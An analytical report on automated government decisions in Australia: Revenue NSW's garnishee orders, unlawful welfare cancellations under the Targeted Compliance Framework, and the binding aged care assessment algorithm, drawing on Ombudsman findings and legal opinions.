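Revenue NSW then asked the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton SC, who advised with Zelie Heger in August 2023 that the version in use since May 2022 was lawful. Both sides agreed that an official could not simply rubber-stamp the list. They disagreed mainly about what the official had to consider:

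- *Whether to enforce at all.* Emmett had come to prefer the view, with "real doubt", that "is to be taken" left the Commissioner some discretion not to enforce. Sexton and Heger thought that enforcement was mandatory.
- *Which method to use.* Emmett thought that the official had to weigh a garnishee order against seizing property or charging land. Sexton and Heger agreed that the official could choose another method, but saw no duty to compare them in each case.
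- *What to make of the unread files.* Emmett thought the official had to consider what kinds of information they were leaving out. Sexton and Heger found no such requirement in the Act.

If the official had so little to decide, a short report and a tick might well be enough. Sexton and Heger added that a ticked box would be initial evidence of a proper decision, and that anyone challenging the order would have to prove that the official had not read or understood the report. That would be difficult for someone who learned of the order only after the money was gone. They acknowledged that a court might think it "artificial" to say that a person could think about thousands of people at once.

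They reasoned in part that the Act involves a high volume of decisions, so Parliament was unlikely to have wanted officials to examine each case in detail. Paul Miller, the NSW Ombudsman, accepted their opinion as the basis for his findings. He thought it reasonable for an agency to follow its Solicitor General where no court had ruled, and the later opinion had been able to respond to Emmett's. But he warned that the argument about volume could be circular. Revenue NSW issued so many orders because it had automated them, so the volume is weak evidence of what Parliament meant in 1996. He added that Parliament had let the Commissioner delegate the power, which could equally suggest that it expected many officials to share the work and consider cases individually.

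### What individual consideration would cost

The argument about volume depends partly on the cost of having people do this work. The estimates in this and the next two paragraphs are this report's own, not figures from Revenue NSW or the Ombudsman. If an official spent two minutes on each order, 1.6 million orders would take about 53,000 hours a year, or some 32 full-time staff working 1,650 hours each. At $150,000 each, including overheads, those staff would cost about $4.8 million. Johnston's figures imply that the orders recovered roughly $16 million.

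The agency could also consider each person once instead of each order separately. Reviewing about 237,548 people would require fewer than five full-time staff at two minutes per person, or 24 at ten minutes. By comparison, an official who spent an entire 7.5-hour day on the list of 7,386 people would have had less than four seconds for each.

Two minutes might be enough to confirm that the conditions were met and to look for a recent letter or a pending application. It would not be enough to find out whether someone owned land, so Sexton and Heger had a reasonable concern about the burden of comparing methods. But the total cost would be manageable for an agency that recovers millions of dollars this way. The agency could also reduce the cost by sending fewer orders to banks where people had no account, though it has little reason to be selective when an order costs almost nothing.

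### The 2024 findings

Miller opened a second investigation on 2 June 2023 and reported on 30 April 2024. He found that Revenue NSW had also used the system from March 2018 to collect other debts to the state, such as ambulance bills and taxi authorisation fees, under the State Debt Recovery Act 2018. His conclusions differed by period and by statute:

| Period | Unpaid fines | Other state debts |
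|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | Contrary to law | Contrary to law (from March 2018) |
| March 2019 to March 2020 | Wrong | Wrong |
| March 2020 to March 2022 | Wrong | System no longer used |
| From March 2022 | No adverse finding | System no longer used |

Conduct can be "wrong" without being illegal. For fines, Miller used the term because the early versions of the Check Summary Report did not give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly record what they had decided or how. Revenue NSW replied that a poor form does not make a decision unlawful. It said its officials were trained and understood both the legal conditions and what the lights meant. Miller accepted that they could have been making lawful decisions, and he had no direct evidence, such as testimony from the officials, that they were not. He therefore made no finding on whether the conduct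 was contrary to law.

This was a cautious conclusion. Better records might have shown whether the officials were considering the orders or just approving them. Because the system did not keep such records, the agency avoided a possible finding of illegality, though it was criticised for their absence.

For other state debts, Miller called the conduct wrong for a different reason, the unacceptable risk of unlawful decisions. The 2018 statute gives the agency a general discretion over garnishee orders, without the words "is to be taken", so an official had more to decide. Miller seriously doubted that the traffic-light process was lawful for these debts, but none of the legal opinions dealt with them, and Revenue NSW had declined his suggestion to ask the Solicitor General.

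The dates also make the later system seem more heavily used than it was. Revenue NSW suspended it, wholly or in part, for all but six weeks between 24 March 2020 and 27 May 2022, largely because of the pandemic, so most of the orders in the "wrong" period were probably made in its first year.

Miller did not recommend refunds for people whose money the agency had taken unlawfully. Even if someone persuaded a court to reverse an order, they would still owe the fine and Revenue NSW could collect it again. He thought this made legal challenges unlikely, so outside supervision was more important. He did not formally criticise the agency for failing to take legal advice in 2016, when less guidance was available, but warned that an agency that failed to take it today could be guilty of maladministration.

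### Suspension and what followed

Revenue NSW suspended the system again around the end of May 2023, after receiving Emmett's latest opinion. In September its staff told the Ombudsman they intended to restart it once they had made the adjustments the Solicitor General had advised.

Miller's recommendations mostly concerned those adjustments and better protection for people on benefits. He asked Revenue NSW to make clear that the list excluded anyone with a pending request to write off a debt, and to make sure that officials saw any individual submissions before approving an order. He also wanted it to remind banks of a federal rule that requires them to leave untouched any benefits paid into an account over the previous four weeks, less withdrawals in that time. The protected amount can be more than the state's minimum balance. He also asked the agency to explain on its website how people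 could challenge an order.

The NSW Government accepted all the recommendations on the day the report came out, and emphasised that the faults dated from the previous government. It said nobody had suggested that Revenue NSW's "current use" of the system was unlawful. But *NSW’s automated debt collection ‘defective’ years after fix*, a news report by Brandon How, described the system as suspended since May 2023. Neither the government nor How gave a restart date.

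### Revenue NSW's defence

After the 2021 report, some journalists compared the system to Robodebt, the federal scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. Johnston rejected the comparison. He said that people on the garnishee list did owe their fines and had received at least three notices over 90 days. He also argued that automation had made the process kinder, because the vulnerability model diverted from enforcement people who would otherwise have lost money.

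Good evidence supports some of this. In November 2018 the model kept about 2,800 people, who owed up to $27 million between them, off the garnishee list. A hardship team could instead phone them and arrange a payment plan or a write-off. A hurried official might well have missed many of these people. Complaints fell from 96 in 2017-18 to 40 the following year, although they had been falling since the agency introduced the protected balance. Sexton and Heger also counted the model in the system's favour, as a sign that the system took some account of personal circumstances.

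But the model could not make the missing legal decision. It was in use for six months before any official had to approve the orders, and during those months the software both excluded vulnerable people and issued orders against everyone else. Miller did not examine the model's design. Revenue NSW reported that it was 96 per cent accurate, but this figure measured how well it matched the agency's own earlier assessments of who was vulnerable. The model was trained on about 60,000 people whom staff had already identified as vulnerable, a group that could not include anyone whose difficulties were unknown to the agency. Data on public housing and poor neighbourhoods helped it find some of the people staff had missed. People who had not contacted the agency were still the hardest to assess, and the garnishee rules were designed to select those same people.

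## Australian welfare payments cancelled after the law had changed

The federal system for penalising job seekers initially followed its statute more closely than Revenue NSW's software, which conflicted with the Fines Act from the start. Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) made penalties compulsory, and the federal software imposed them. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", but nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff, and the automatic cancellations continued for 27 months.

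The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in August 2025 that these cancellations were contrary to law. They affected 964 people. (Some outlets printed 9,642, apparently because they read a footnote number as the last digit.)

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Targeted Compliance Framework began on 1 July 2018. For most job seekers, a private company under contract to the government, known as a provider, sets the compulsory tasks and keeps track of them. The framework sorts people into a Green, a Warning and a Penalty Zone:

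1. A person in the Green Zone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit from the provider and moves to the Warning Zone.
2. After three demerits, the provider holds a "capability interview" to check whether the tasks suit the person. Someone who cannot manage them returns to the Green Zone.
3. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia carries out its own capability assessment. People it finds unable to meet their requirements return to the Green Zone with no demerits. The others enter the Penalty Zone.
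4. In the Penalty Zone, Services Australia investigates each further failure. A person without a reasonable excuse faces the escalating penalties described earlier, with cancellation after the third failure.

Cancellation usually follows the eighth failure, according to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. A person who skips a job interview can reach the capability checks sooner. A person leaves the Warning Zone after six months of full compliance and the Penalty Zone after three. Someone who successfully reapplies after a cancellation starts again in the Penalty Zone.

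### One word in the statute

The amendment to section 42AF(2) took effect on 8 April 2022. It left both conditions for a penalty in place and changed only what followed from them:

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | The Secretary is satisfied that the person has persistently failed to meet obligations | The same |
| Second condition | The person has not satisfied the Secretary that there was a reasonable excuse | The same |
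| Legal consequence | The Secretary "must" determine a penalty | The Secretary "may" determine a penalty |
| What staff considered | Whether there was a reasonable excuse | The same |
| What the software did after a third failure without an excuse | Cancelled the payment | The same |

A Services Australia officer still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer accepted the excuse, the payment continued. If not, the officer recorded the failure and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The process had no step where an officer could prevent the cancellation if they thought the person had no reasonable excuse but that cancelling the payment would be pointless or cruel.

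Besides the problem with the software, the Ombudsman found that officers were not considering the new question. If a programmer had replaced the automatic cancellation with a "cancel" button, officers would probably have pressed it whenever they rejected an excuse, because nobody had told them there was anything more to decide.

This makes the case different from the bank orders in New South Wales, where an official approved thousands at once. Here a human looked at each person's situation and made a real judgement, but only on one of the two questions that now had to be decided under the law. Section 6A treats a program's decision as the Secretary's, but it could not supply a judgement on the other question.

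*Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman's second report, gives a total of 985 cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, or about eight a week nationwide. That is too few to explain the automation. Officers were already investigating every case, so asking whether cancellation was appropriate might have added a few minutes to each.

Many of the people affected would have found it hard to object. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of them, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the providers' services. Almost a quarter of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

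### An amendment that was supposed to change nothing

Both agencies told the Ombudsman that they had not changed their processes or software in response to the amendment. They had understood it as support for what they already did, and there was some basis for this. Officers sometimes reinstated a payment soon after cancelling it, when the person came forward late with a good excuse, and the amendment was meant to help with that practice. The explanatory memorandum, which sets out a bill's purpose for Parliament, also reflected the view that processes would stay the same.

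But Parliament did not limit the word "may" to late excuses. Under the same memorandum, the Secretary could decline to cancel where a penalty would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". The agencies' expectations could not narrow such a broad statutory discretion. Nor did the amendment match existing practice, because officers had not been considering whether to cancel.

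The misunderstanding began inside DEWR. Its policy team knew that software cancelled the payments and assumed that the legal team knew this too. The legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording required, and later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". The lawyers had therefore drafted a discretion for a person to exercise, although the colleagues instructing them expected the cancellations to remain automated.

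Services Australia nearly found the problem in April 2021, a month before the bill reached Parliament, when it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later. Afterwards, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and that it understood that Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view.

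The Ombudsman thought the speed of the work had contributed. This was a small change in a large bill, and the agencies had only weeks to review it. DEWR said it had consulted other bodies, including the Attorney-General's Department, but produced no evidence of this. Those bodies would have struggled to help unless DEWR had told them how the software worked.

### Tests that started from the wrong place

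Before each release, DEWR tested whether its software followed the business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. Since nobody had revised the rules for cancellation, software that applied the old law would pass. Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation and policy supported its decisions. But its staff assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful, so the Ombudsman thought these checks were unlikely to reveal the fault. The agreement between the two agencies required Services Australia only to provide case studies when DEWR asked for them.

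The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions recommends that agencies base tests on the legislation and repeat them whenever they modify a system. The advice to repeat tests would not have been enough here, because the agencies had not modified the system when the law changed. The guide also recommends continuous monitoring throughout a system's life, which would have been more useful. An agency could also require someone to compare the code with the statute after every amendment, even if no one expects the code to change.

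### Ten months from warning to pause

The error came to light in September 2023, when external lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July and received the final advice in September.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted on the first warning, but had no doubt that it should have acted soon after the draft advice. By waiting, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. Continuing the cancellations risked far more harm than pausing them. If DEWR had paused and the lawyers had been wrong, some penalties would have come late or not at all. By continuing, it risked unlawfully taking four weeks' income from people already below the poverty line. If cancellations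 occurred at a steady rate, roughly 350 of the 985 came after the first warning, including more than 100 after the draft advice.

DEWR did not announce the pause when it took effect. A note in quarterly statistics mentioned it in November 2024, and the Secretary discussed it publicly in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still writing to tell people that their next failure could lead to cancellation, although that penalty had been on hold for seven months.

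The department also had trouble stopping the software from cancelling payments. On 24 September 2024 the Secretary, who had the legal power to do so, paused a separate kind of cancellation under section 42AM, which applies when someone whose payment is suspended does not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The system still cancelled the payments of 45 more people between October and December because its code had not been changed to apply the pause.

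### Safeguards that stayed in draft

In 2022 Parliament required digital safeguards, now called the Digital Protections Framework, which had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The government had added this requirement in response to concerns about the bill. DEWR still has the framework only in draft.

DEWR drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the royal commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023, the Secretary postponed the work to keep it consistent with planned rules on automated decisions across the federal government. The Ombudsman rejected this reason because the Secretary could have revised the framework if the later rules differed, and job seekers would have had some protection in the meantime. Parliament had set no deadline, which in the Ombudsman's view meant the Secretary should act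 as soon as reasonably practicable.

Having the draft framework in place earlier might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations. DEWR told the Ombudsman that the draft largely put existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the error. The Ombudsman thought the draft's duties to check the quality of technological processes and make decisions reasonably transparent could at least have reduced the risk.

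### Why nobody could vouch for the software

In December 2024 DEWR commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to examine whether the framework's software followed the law and government policy. For *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte analysed the code, conducted interviews and reviewed departmental documents. It concluded that it could not give an assurance that the software complied. Deloitte reissued the report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and a mistaken summary of a court case, and said the corrections did not affect its findings.

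The main difficulty was that the system lacked traceability, which is a documented link from each provision of the statute, through the policy, to the line of code that applies it. DEWR had lists of more than 370 business rules but had not consistently recorded their legal basis. Its documents mixed rules about when a person should face a penalty with rules that only kept the software running. No complete diagram showed how a person moved through the system. To find out why the system had penalised someone, staff had to reverse-engineer the software and its records.

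Deloitte also asked for evidence that the Secretary or a delegate had made the discretionary decisions the statute reserved for them. DEWR provided no record of human decision-making, and nobody Deloitte interviewed knew of any. Without such records, a tribunal could struggle to establish what had happened, even if an officer had considered the case carefully.

The code had also deteriorated. Programmers had written exceptions directly into it and made emergency fixes without following the original design. Deloitte attributed this to limited funding, poor planning, and staff not always following the department's rules for testing changes.

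The system was hard to repair. From 2018, a software fault kept some people in the Penalty Zone too long, which exposed them to penalties they should not have faced. According to the Ombudsman, DEWR's IT team identified this fault in April 2020 and a related one in June 2021. Together they affected 1,165 people. The department fixed both in 2023, but the fixes introduced a third fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. A fourth fault, also present from the start, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them.

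Deloitte thought "defect" was an imprecise word for such faults because the software worked as designed, but its designers had translated the rules into code incorrectly. The unlawful cancellations were similar, except that the code had become wrong when the law changed.

Deloitte nevertheless argued against suspending the whole framework. The confirmed faults had affected 1,326 people in five years, in a system that handled hundreds of thousands of cases a quarter, and Deloitte put the detected error rate below 0.01 per cent. This figure is not very reassuring, because it covers only the errors DEWR had found, and many of Deloitte's interviewees suspected there were more. It also leaves out the 964 people whose payments were cancelled unlawfully. Every cancellation under section 42AF(2) after the amendment was an error. The rate is also lower because it counts many cases in which nobody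 faced a penalty.

### The companies whose decisions feed the penalties

All 964 people were clients of private providers when they lost their payments. The Secretary has delegated several statutory powers to these companies. Providers set the tasks in a person's "job plan", decide whether the person had a valid reason for missing one, record demerits and suspend payments. Services Australia decides on financial penalties, but people reach the Penalty Zone mainly because of what providers have recorded. Providers are also supposed to help the same people find work, so a job seeker may have to confide in the company that can suspend their payments.

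In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman examined what happened when officials checked the providers' work:

| What officials checked | Period | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 18,170 failures reported in the Penalty Zone | April 2022 to July 2024 | Services Australia rejected 27% |
| 3,820 people referred after repeated demerits or a fast-tracked failure | July to September 2024 | Services Australia found 51% unable to meet their job plans |
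| Failures that had led to someone entering the Penalty Zone | July 2022 to July 2024 | DEWR removed 17% |
| A sample of providers' capability interviews | Early 2024 | 54% did not follow the correct procedure for updating a person's requirements |

When Services Australia rejected a reported failure, the most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, for example when someone turned up on the wrong day. Each accounted for about a fifth of the rejections.

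Services Australia objected to a draft of the report that described the 51 per cent as provider decisions it had "overturned". An assessment tests whether a person can manage the tasks now, and in about 60 per cent of these cases the main reason for the result was information the person had only just disclosed. The objection is fair, and the Ombudsman changed the wording. But providers should already have held a capability interview with most of these people. The providers' notes the Ombudsman saw were often minimal and generic. The outcome also depended heavily on whether job seekers could explain personal problems to an official they had never met.

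Job seekers have little chance to correct the record earlier. Services Australia does not review demerits and sends people who dispute them back to the provider or to DEWR. Job seekers cannot appeal the capability assessment either, because it is an administrative process and not a decision under social security law. A person can receive five demerits and undergo an assessment without a right to independent review. They can challenge a suspension or financial penalty, but only after their payments have stopped.

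People in the other zones had five business days to give a reason or get back in touch before a suspension took effect, but people in the Penalty Zone lost access to their payment as soon as the provider reported a failure. Services Australia later rejected about 4,900 of these reported failures. People received the withheld money once the suspension ended, which was too late for any rent due in the meantime.

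Suspensions affected far more people than cancellations. In 2023-24, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, of whom 6,895 also faced a financial penalty. Suspensions continued during the pauses on cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, cited departmental data showing that providers' suspension notices rose from 504,000 to 618,000 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

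### Who supervises the providers

DEWR pays the providers and is responsible for supervising them. At the time of the Ombudsman's second investigation, 41 providers operated at 1,486 sites. DEWR told the investigators early on that it had a data tool that could detect suspicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in demerits or an appointment that a provider had backdated to penalise someone. It later corrected this, saying the tool was unfinished.

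The published performance ratings were also of limited use. Under DEWR's rules, a provider received a "moderate" rating on any measure for which there was too little data. The Ombudsman pointed out that a provider with poor results could benefit from withholding evidence. DEWR had received more than 10,000 complaints about providers in two years, but it could not say how they had ended because it did not record outcomes until March 2025.

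Over the same two years, DEWR issued 11 warning notices and put one provider on a performance improvement plan. It also sent 29 providers a total of 85 requests to explain inappropriate use of the framework, all between May and July 2024. After a later, stricter review of 176 licences, it declined to extend ten. Even so, providers rarely faced consequences if officials often reversed their decisions, while their clients could lose a payment for missing an appointment.

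### Repaying the people affected

DEWR assessed whether each person whose payment it had unlawfully cancelled would have kept it if an official had exercised the discretion properly, rather than refunding everyone. It did this under a federal scheme that compensates people for losses caused by defective administration. Reviewers first checked existing records. If these contained relevant information that was overlooked in the original decision, the person received the lost benefit. Otherwise DEWR wrote to ask for more information, for example about illness, violence at home or lack of transport.

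By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964. It had paid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each, which is roughly four weeks of benefit.

The Ombudsman considered this approach unfair. DEWR had made the error and taken years to contact people, and was now asking them to document their circumstances at the time of the cancellation. Its first letter did not tell them when that was. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees as a result of the cancellation had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by December.

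DEWR's test has some merit, because compensation usually depends on what would have happened without the error, and some of these people might have lost their payments anyway. But the test is hard to apply when no official ever considered the question and the records are thin. It also seems to have missed people with good claims. DEWR asked 361 people for more information and only 54 replied, of whom 37 received compensation. People with strong cases were probably more likely to reply, so the success rate among the other 307 would have been lower, but it is unlikely that almost none of them had a good claim. Refunding everyone would have meant paying 313 more people, at a cost of about $450,000 if they had lost the average amount.

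### What the agencies changed and what has resumed

In December 2025, DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department" (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025). Services Australia formally declined one, a review of immediate suspensions in the Penalty Zone, because it considered that a policy matter for DEWR. DEWR's current rules give people who miss a task five business days before a suspension and mention no exception for the Penalty Zone, so DEWR appears to have ended immediate suspensions there.

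By then the legal problems extended well beyond the 964 people. In March 2025, DEWR had paused several more kinds of penalty because of failures that ACOSS, the national welfare council, said affected more than 10,000 people. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced funding for human decision-makers and for compensation, and promised to remove automation "where required by law". Simon Duggan, the department's Secretary, reported further progress in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* in August 2026. The two agencies now have a protocol for who must consult whom when legislation changes.

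Two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026. Payments can again be suspended when someone refuses suitable work, and cancelled under section 42AM when someone with a suspended payment does not reconnect within four weeks. Before the restart, DEWR cleared all recorded failures and lifted active suspensions. It also corrected the dates the software used for the four-week period, because an earlier version had given people two days too few. Provider staff must now complete training before they can use the compliance functions.

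Duggan is keeping reductions and cancellations under section 42AF(2) on hold until officials are in place to consider each person's circumstances. He expects them to be in place in early 2027.

Welfare and legal groups opposed the October restart. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they said DEWR had not answered their questions about whether the system was lawful. They also said the returning powers had led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause. Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy body that signed the statement, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman's two reports did not rule on the section 42AM cancellations, although the second mentioned concerns about them. Since October, DEWR has been inviting people affected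 by incorrect cancellations, in batches, to claim compensation.

The groups also disagree with the government about how much human involvement the resumed cancellations need. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre objected that they can happen "without human oversight". The improvements DEWR lists cover dates, notices, training and monitoring, but do not include having an official consider each cancellation under section 42AM. Duggan's plans for more human decision-making concern the penalties still on hold. If section 42AM does require an official to consider each case, the extra work would be modest. At ten minutes each, 80,000 cancellations a year would take about 13,300 hours, or the work of about eight full-time staff.

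## Aged care assessments that no official may change

Since November 2025, software has determined how much home care the federal government will fund for an older Australian and how urgently the person needs it. An assessor interviews the person and a delegate signs the decision, but neither may substitute a different result, even if both think the result is wrong. The legislation removed officials' discretion over these assessments, whereas the job seeker cancellations were unlawful because Parliament had given officials discretion and nobody exercised it.

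### From the interview to the budget

Support at Home is a federal program that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and personal care so older people can stay in their homes. It has eight levels of ongoing support, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). The program also has three short-term categories, including one for people with three months or less to live.

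An assessor asks the person about their health, daily life and existing help, usually at their home, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The IAT contains 11 standard, validated clinical questionnaires and tests, and assessors use only the ones that fit the person's circumstances. The version the department trialled in 2023 had tests of mobility, continence, depression and cognition, including a cognitive test designed for Indigenous people.

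Two separate algorithms then use the answers. One sets the classification, which can be one of the eight Support at Home levels, a place in the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Program, or no ongoing home support at all. The other sets a priority category for Support at Home, which affects how long the person waits. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three layers in the classification algorithm:

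1. It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
2. It considers how well the help they already have meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

The Aged Care Rules 2025, legislation made under the Aged Care Act 2024, spell out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, which are not in the rules. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight, estimated statistically from earlier cases, and adds up the results.

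The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department told a reporter it was not aware of any use of AI in these assessments. The system can fairly be called rule-based, since it applies the same fixed formula to everyone. But part of that formula came from data, so comparing the code with the statute would not be enough to check it.

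### A signature without a choice

Under the Aged Care Act, the delegate decides whether the person can have access to funded services (section 65) and what their classification is (section 78). When deciding the classification, the delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Section 81-10 of the rules sets the criteria for each level, and the department reads that section as ruling out an ongoing classification that differs from the IAT's result. If the tool produces level 5, the assessor has to recommend level 5 and the delegate has to approve it.

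Staff may override the result only to recommend a short-term pathway, transition care or residential care. In written answers for assessors, the department ruled out overrides for First Nations people. When asked whether the calculation would take hardship or other extenuating circumstances into account, the department referred only to the three layers.

When the new law began, the software still had an override function. The system asked any assessor who used it to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers. The job seeker system had the opposite mismatch, because its process had no step for making a choice that the law allowed.

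An older person challenging an assessment in court cannot argue, as the job seekers could, that a delegate ignored or fettered a discretion, because the delegate had none. They can still argue that the assessor recorded the wrong facts, that the software misapplied the rules, or that the rules go beyond what the Act permits.

The third layer might support another argument, because section 78 refers to criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe, and an equation missing from the rules may not meet that description. However, a court might find that the rules need only identify the compounding factors and can leave the arithmetic to the department.

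A person who disagrees with the classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. A merits reviewer normally has the same powers as the original decision-maker, and so the same limits. They can correct a wrong answer about whether the person can shower alone, but if all the answers are right, they have to accept the resulting classification.

Reviews still change many results. Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, reported that reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, which suggests that contested results often depend on answers that a second person would record differently. This is not an error rate for the whole system, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case.

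### How the override ended

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided, in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget, to remove the override. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, when the new Act and Support at Home began.

According to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, assessors had been told they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. The department's emails show officials still discussing example scenarios less than two weeks before the start date. The department planned to send out the revised assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the start date, and prepared talking points for calls to the assessment organisations. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, described the finished system as a betrayal of what the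 group had meant to build.

An earlier review for the department had also assumed that a human might make the final decision. In 2023 the department tried out the IAT's questions for three months and collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, an actuarial consulting firm, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system.

Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024-25 without determining the funding, and it thought such a trial period was prudent. It called the department's freedom to keep a human decision-maker "an important consideration" in its review and a limitation of its opinion. It did not review the modelling or consider whether the system would work well enough to replace human decisions. The review therefore does not support the step the department took in November 2025, but it does not show that the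 step was a mistake either.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the decision and called for human oversight, transparency and access to review.

The report, released on 26 October 2026, mainly found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. After the job seeker investigation, the Ombudsman had said in a media release, *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), that the public needed confidence in automated decisions "being made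 responsibly and according to law". The aged care report shows that an agency can fail to make such decisions responsibly even when its officials follow the law.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. The first was that people should be able to seek review and get a plain-language explanation, and that the algorithms and the business rules behind them should be public. The second was that a body should audit and monitor automated decisions, which would be harder for one department to achieve alone.

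The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible. The official was right that a regression equation is simple enough for a statistician to check, but the department had not published the equations, so applicants and outside experts could not see how the third layer worked. The department could remove most of the obscurity by publishing them.

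On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. Reproducibility is a good test of transparency because an expert who cannot reproduce a result cannot tell whether the software calculated it correctly.

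The investigation did not test whether the classifications were clinically correct or measure how often people received a wrong one. The report is strong evidence about legal authority and openness, but it does not show whether the algorithm does better or worse than the assessors it overrules.

### The case for consistency

The government's main argument is that aged care funding is limited, so people with the same needs should receive the same support. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. People may also have to wait for a place after the assessment. The government released 83,000 additional Support at Home places in 2025-26 and a further 32,000 early in the next financial year, according to Aged Care Insite, a trade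 news site.

When places are scarce, an assessor who moves one person up the queue moves others down. The assessor meets the person who benefits, and perhaps their family, but not the people who will wait longer. If assessors could change priorities freely, applicants with articulate relatives or a sympathetic assessor would probably do better than people with neither. This objection to overrides is particularly strong for priority categories, because a place in a queue matters only relative to other people's places. It also applies to classifications if the total budget is fixed.

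Sam Rae, the aged care minister, also disputes that the system has taken people out of the process. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he distinguished human assessors' "subjective clinical data collection" from the software's "objective application" of the rules. He had told Parliament in February that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", HelloCare reported. Assessors do need professional judgement for many of the answers, such as whether someone who says they can cook can do so safely.

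That is a reasonable reply to independent Senator David Pocock, who asked at the Senate hearing what the assessors were for. It is also why the comparison with Robodebt is imperfect. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has made that comparison because assessors cannot depart from the algorithm's result. But Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* pointed out that Robodebt sent debt notices without anyone looking at the individual case, while an aged care assessor meets the person.

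However, an assessor can record every answer accurately and still see that the resulting level would leave the person unsafe. Before November 2025, the assessor could act on that concern.

The department also argues that it built the algorithm on extensive evidence. It told the Ombudsman about the 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and said that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024-25 had informed later changes to the algorithm. But officials told a Senate committee that the algorithm now in use had no live trial before its launch, according to The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, an opposition press release. Both accounts can be true, because the department tested the questions on real people and used the answers to develop the formula, but did not test the final formula before making it binding. The Ombudsman also pointed out that the trials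 and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The trial data may also have given the algorithm some of the strengths and weaknesses of human assessors. The trial recorded both people's answers and the services that assessors recommended for them. If the department fitted its equations to those recommendations, the algorithm roughly reproduces the average judgement of the trial's assessors. Averaging evens out the differences between strict and generous assessors, which helps the government's case, but it does not correct mistakes that most of them made.

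### How much assessors differ

There is little published evidence on how much these assessors vary. The Council of Elders (2026), a group of older Australians who advise the minister, noted fairness problems under the previous arrangements, which supports the government's reason for standardising. But it also reported, without giving figures, that inconsistent training was still leading assessors to produce different assessments with the IAT.

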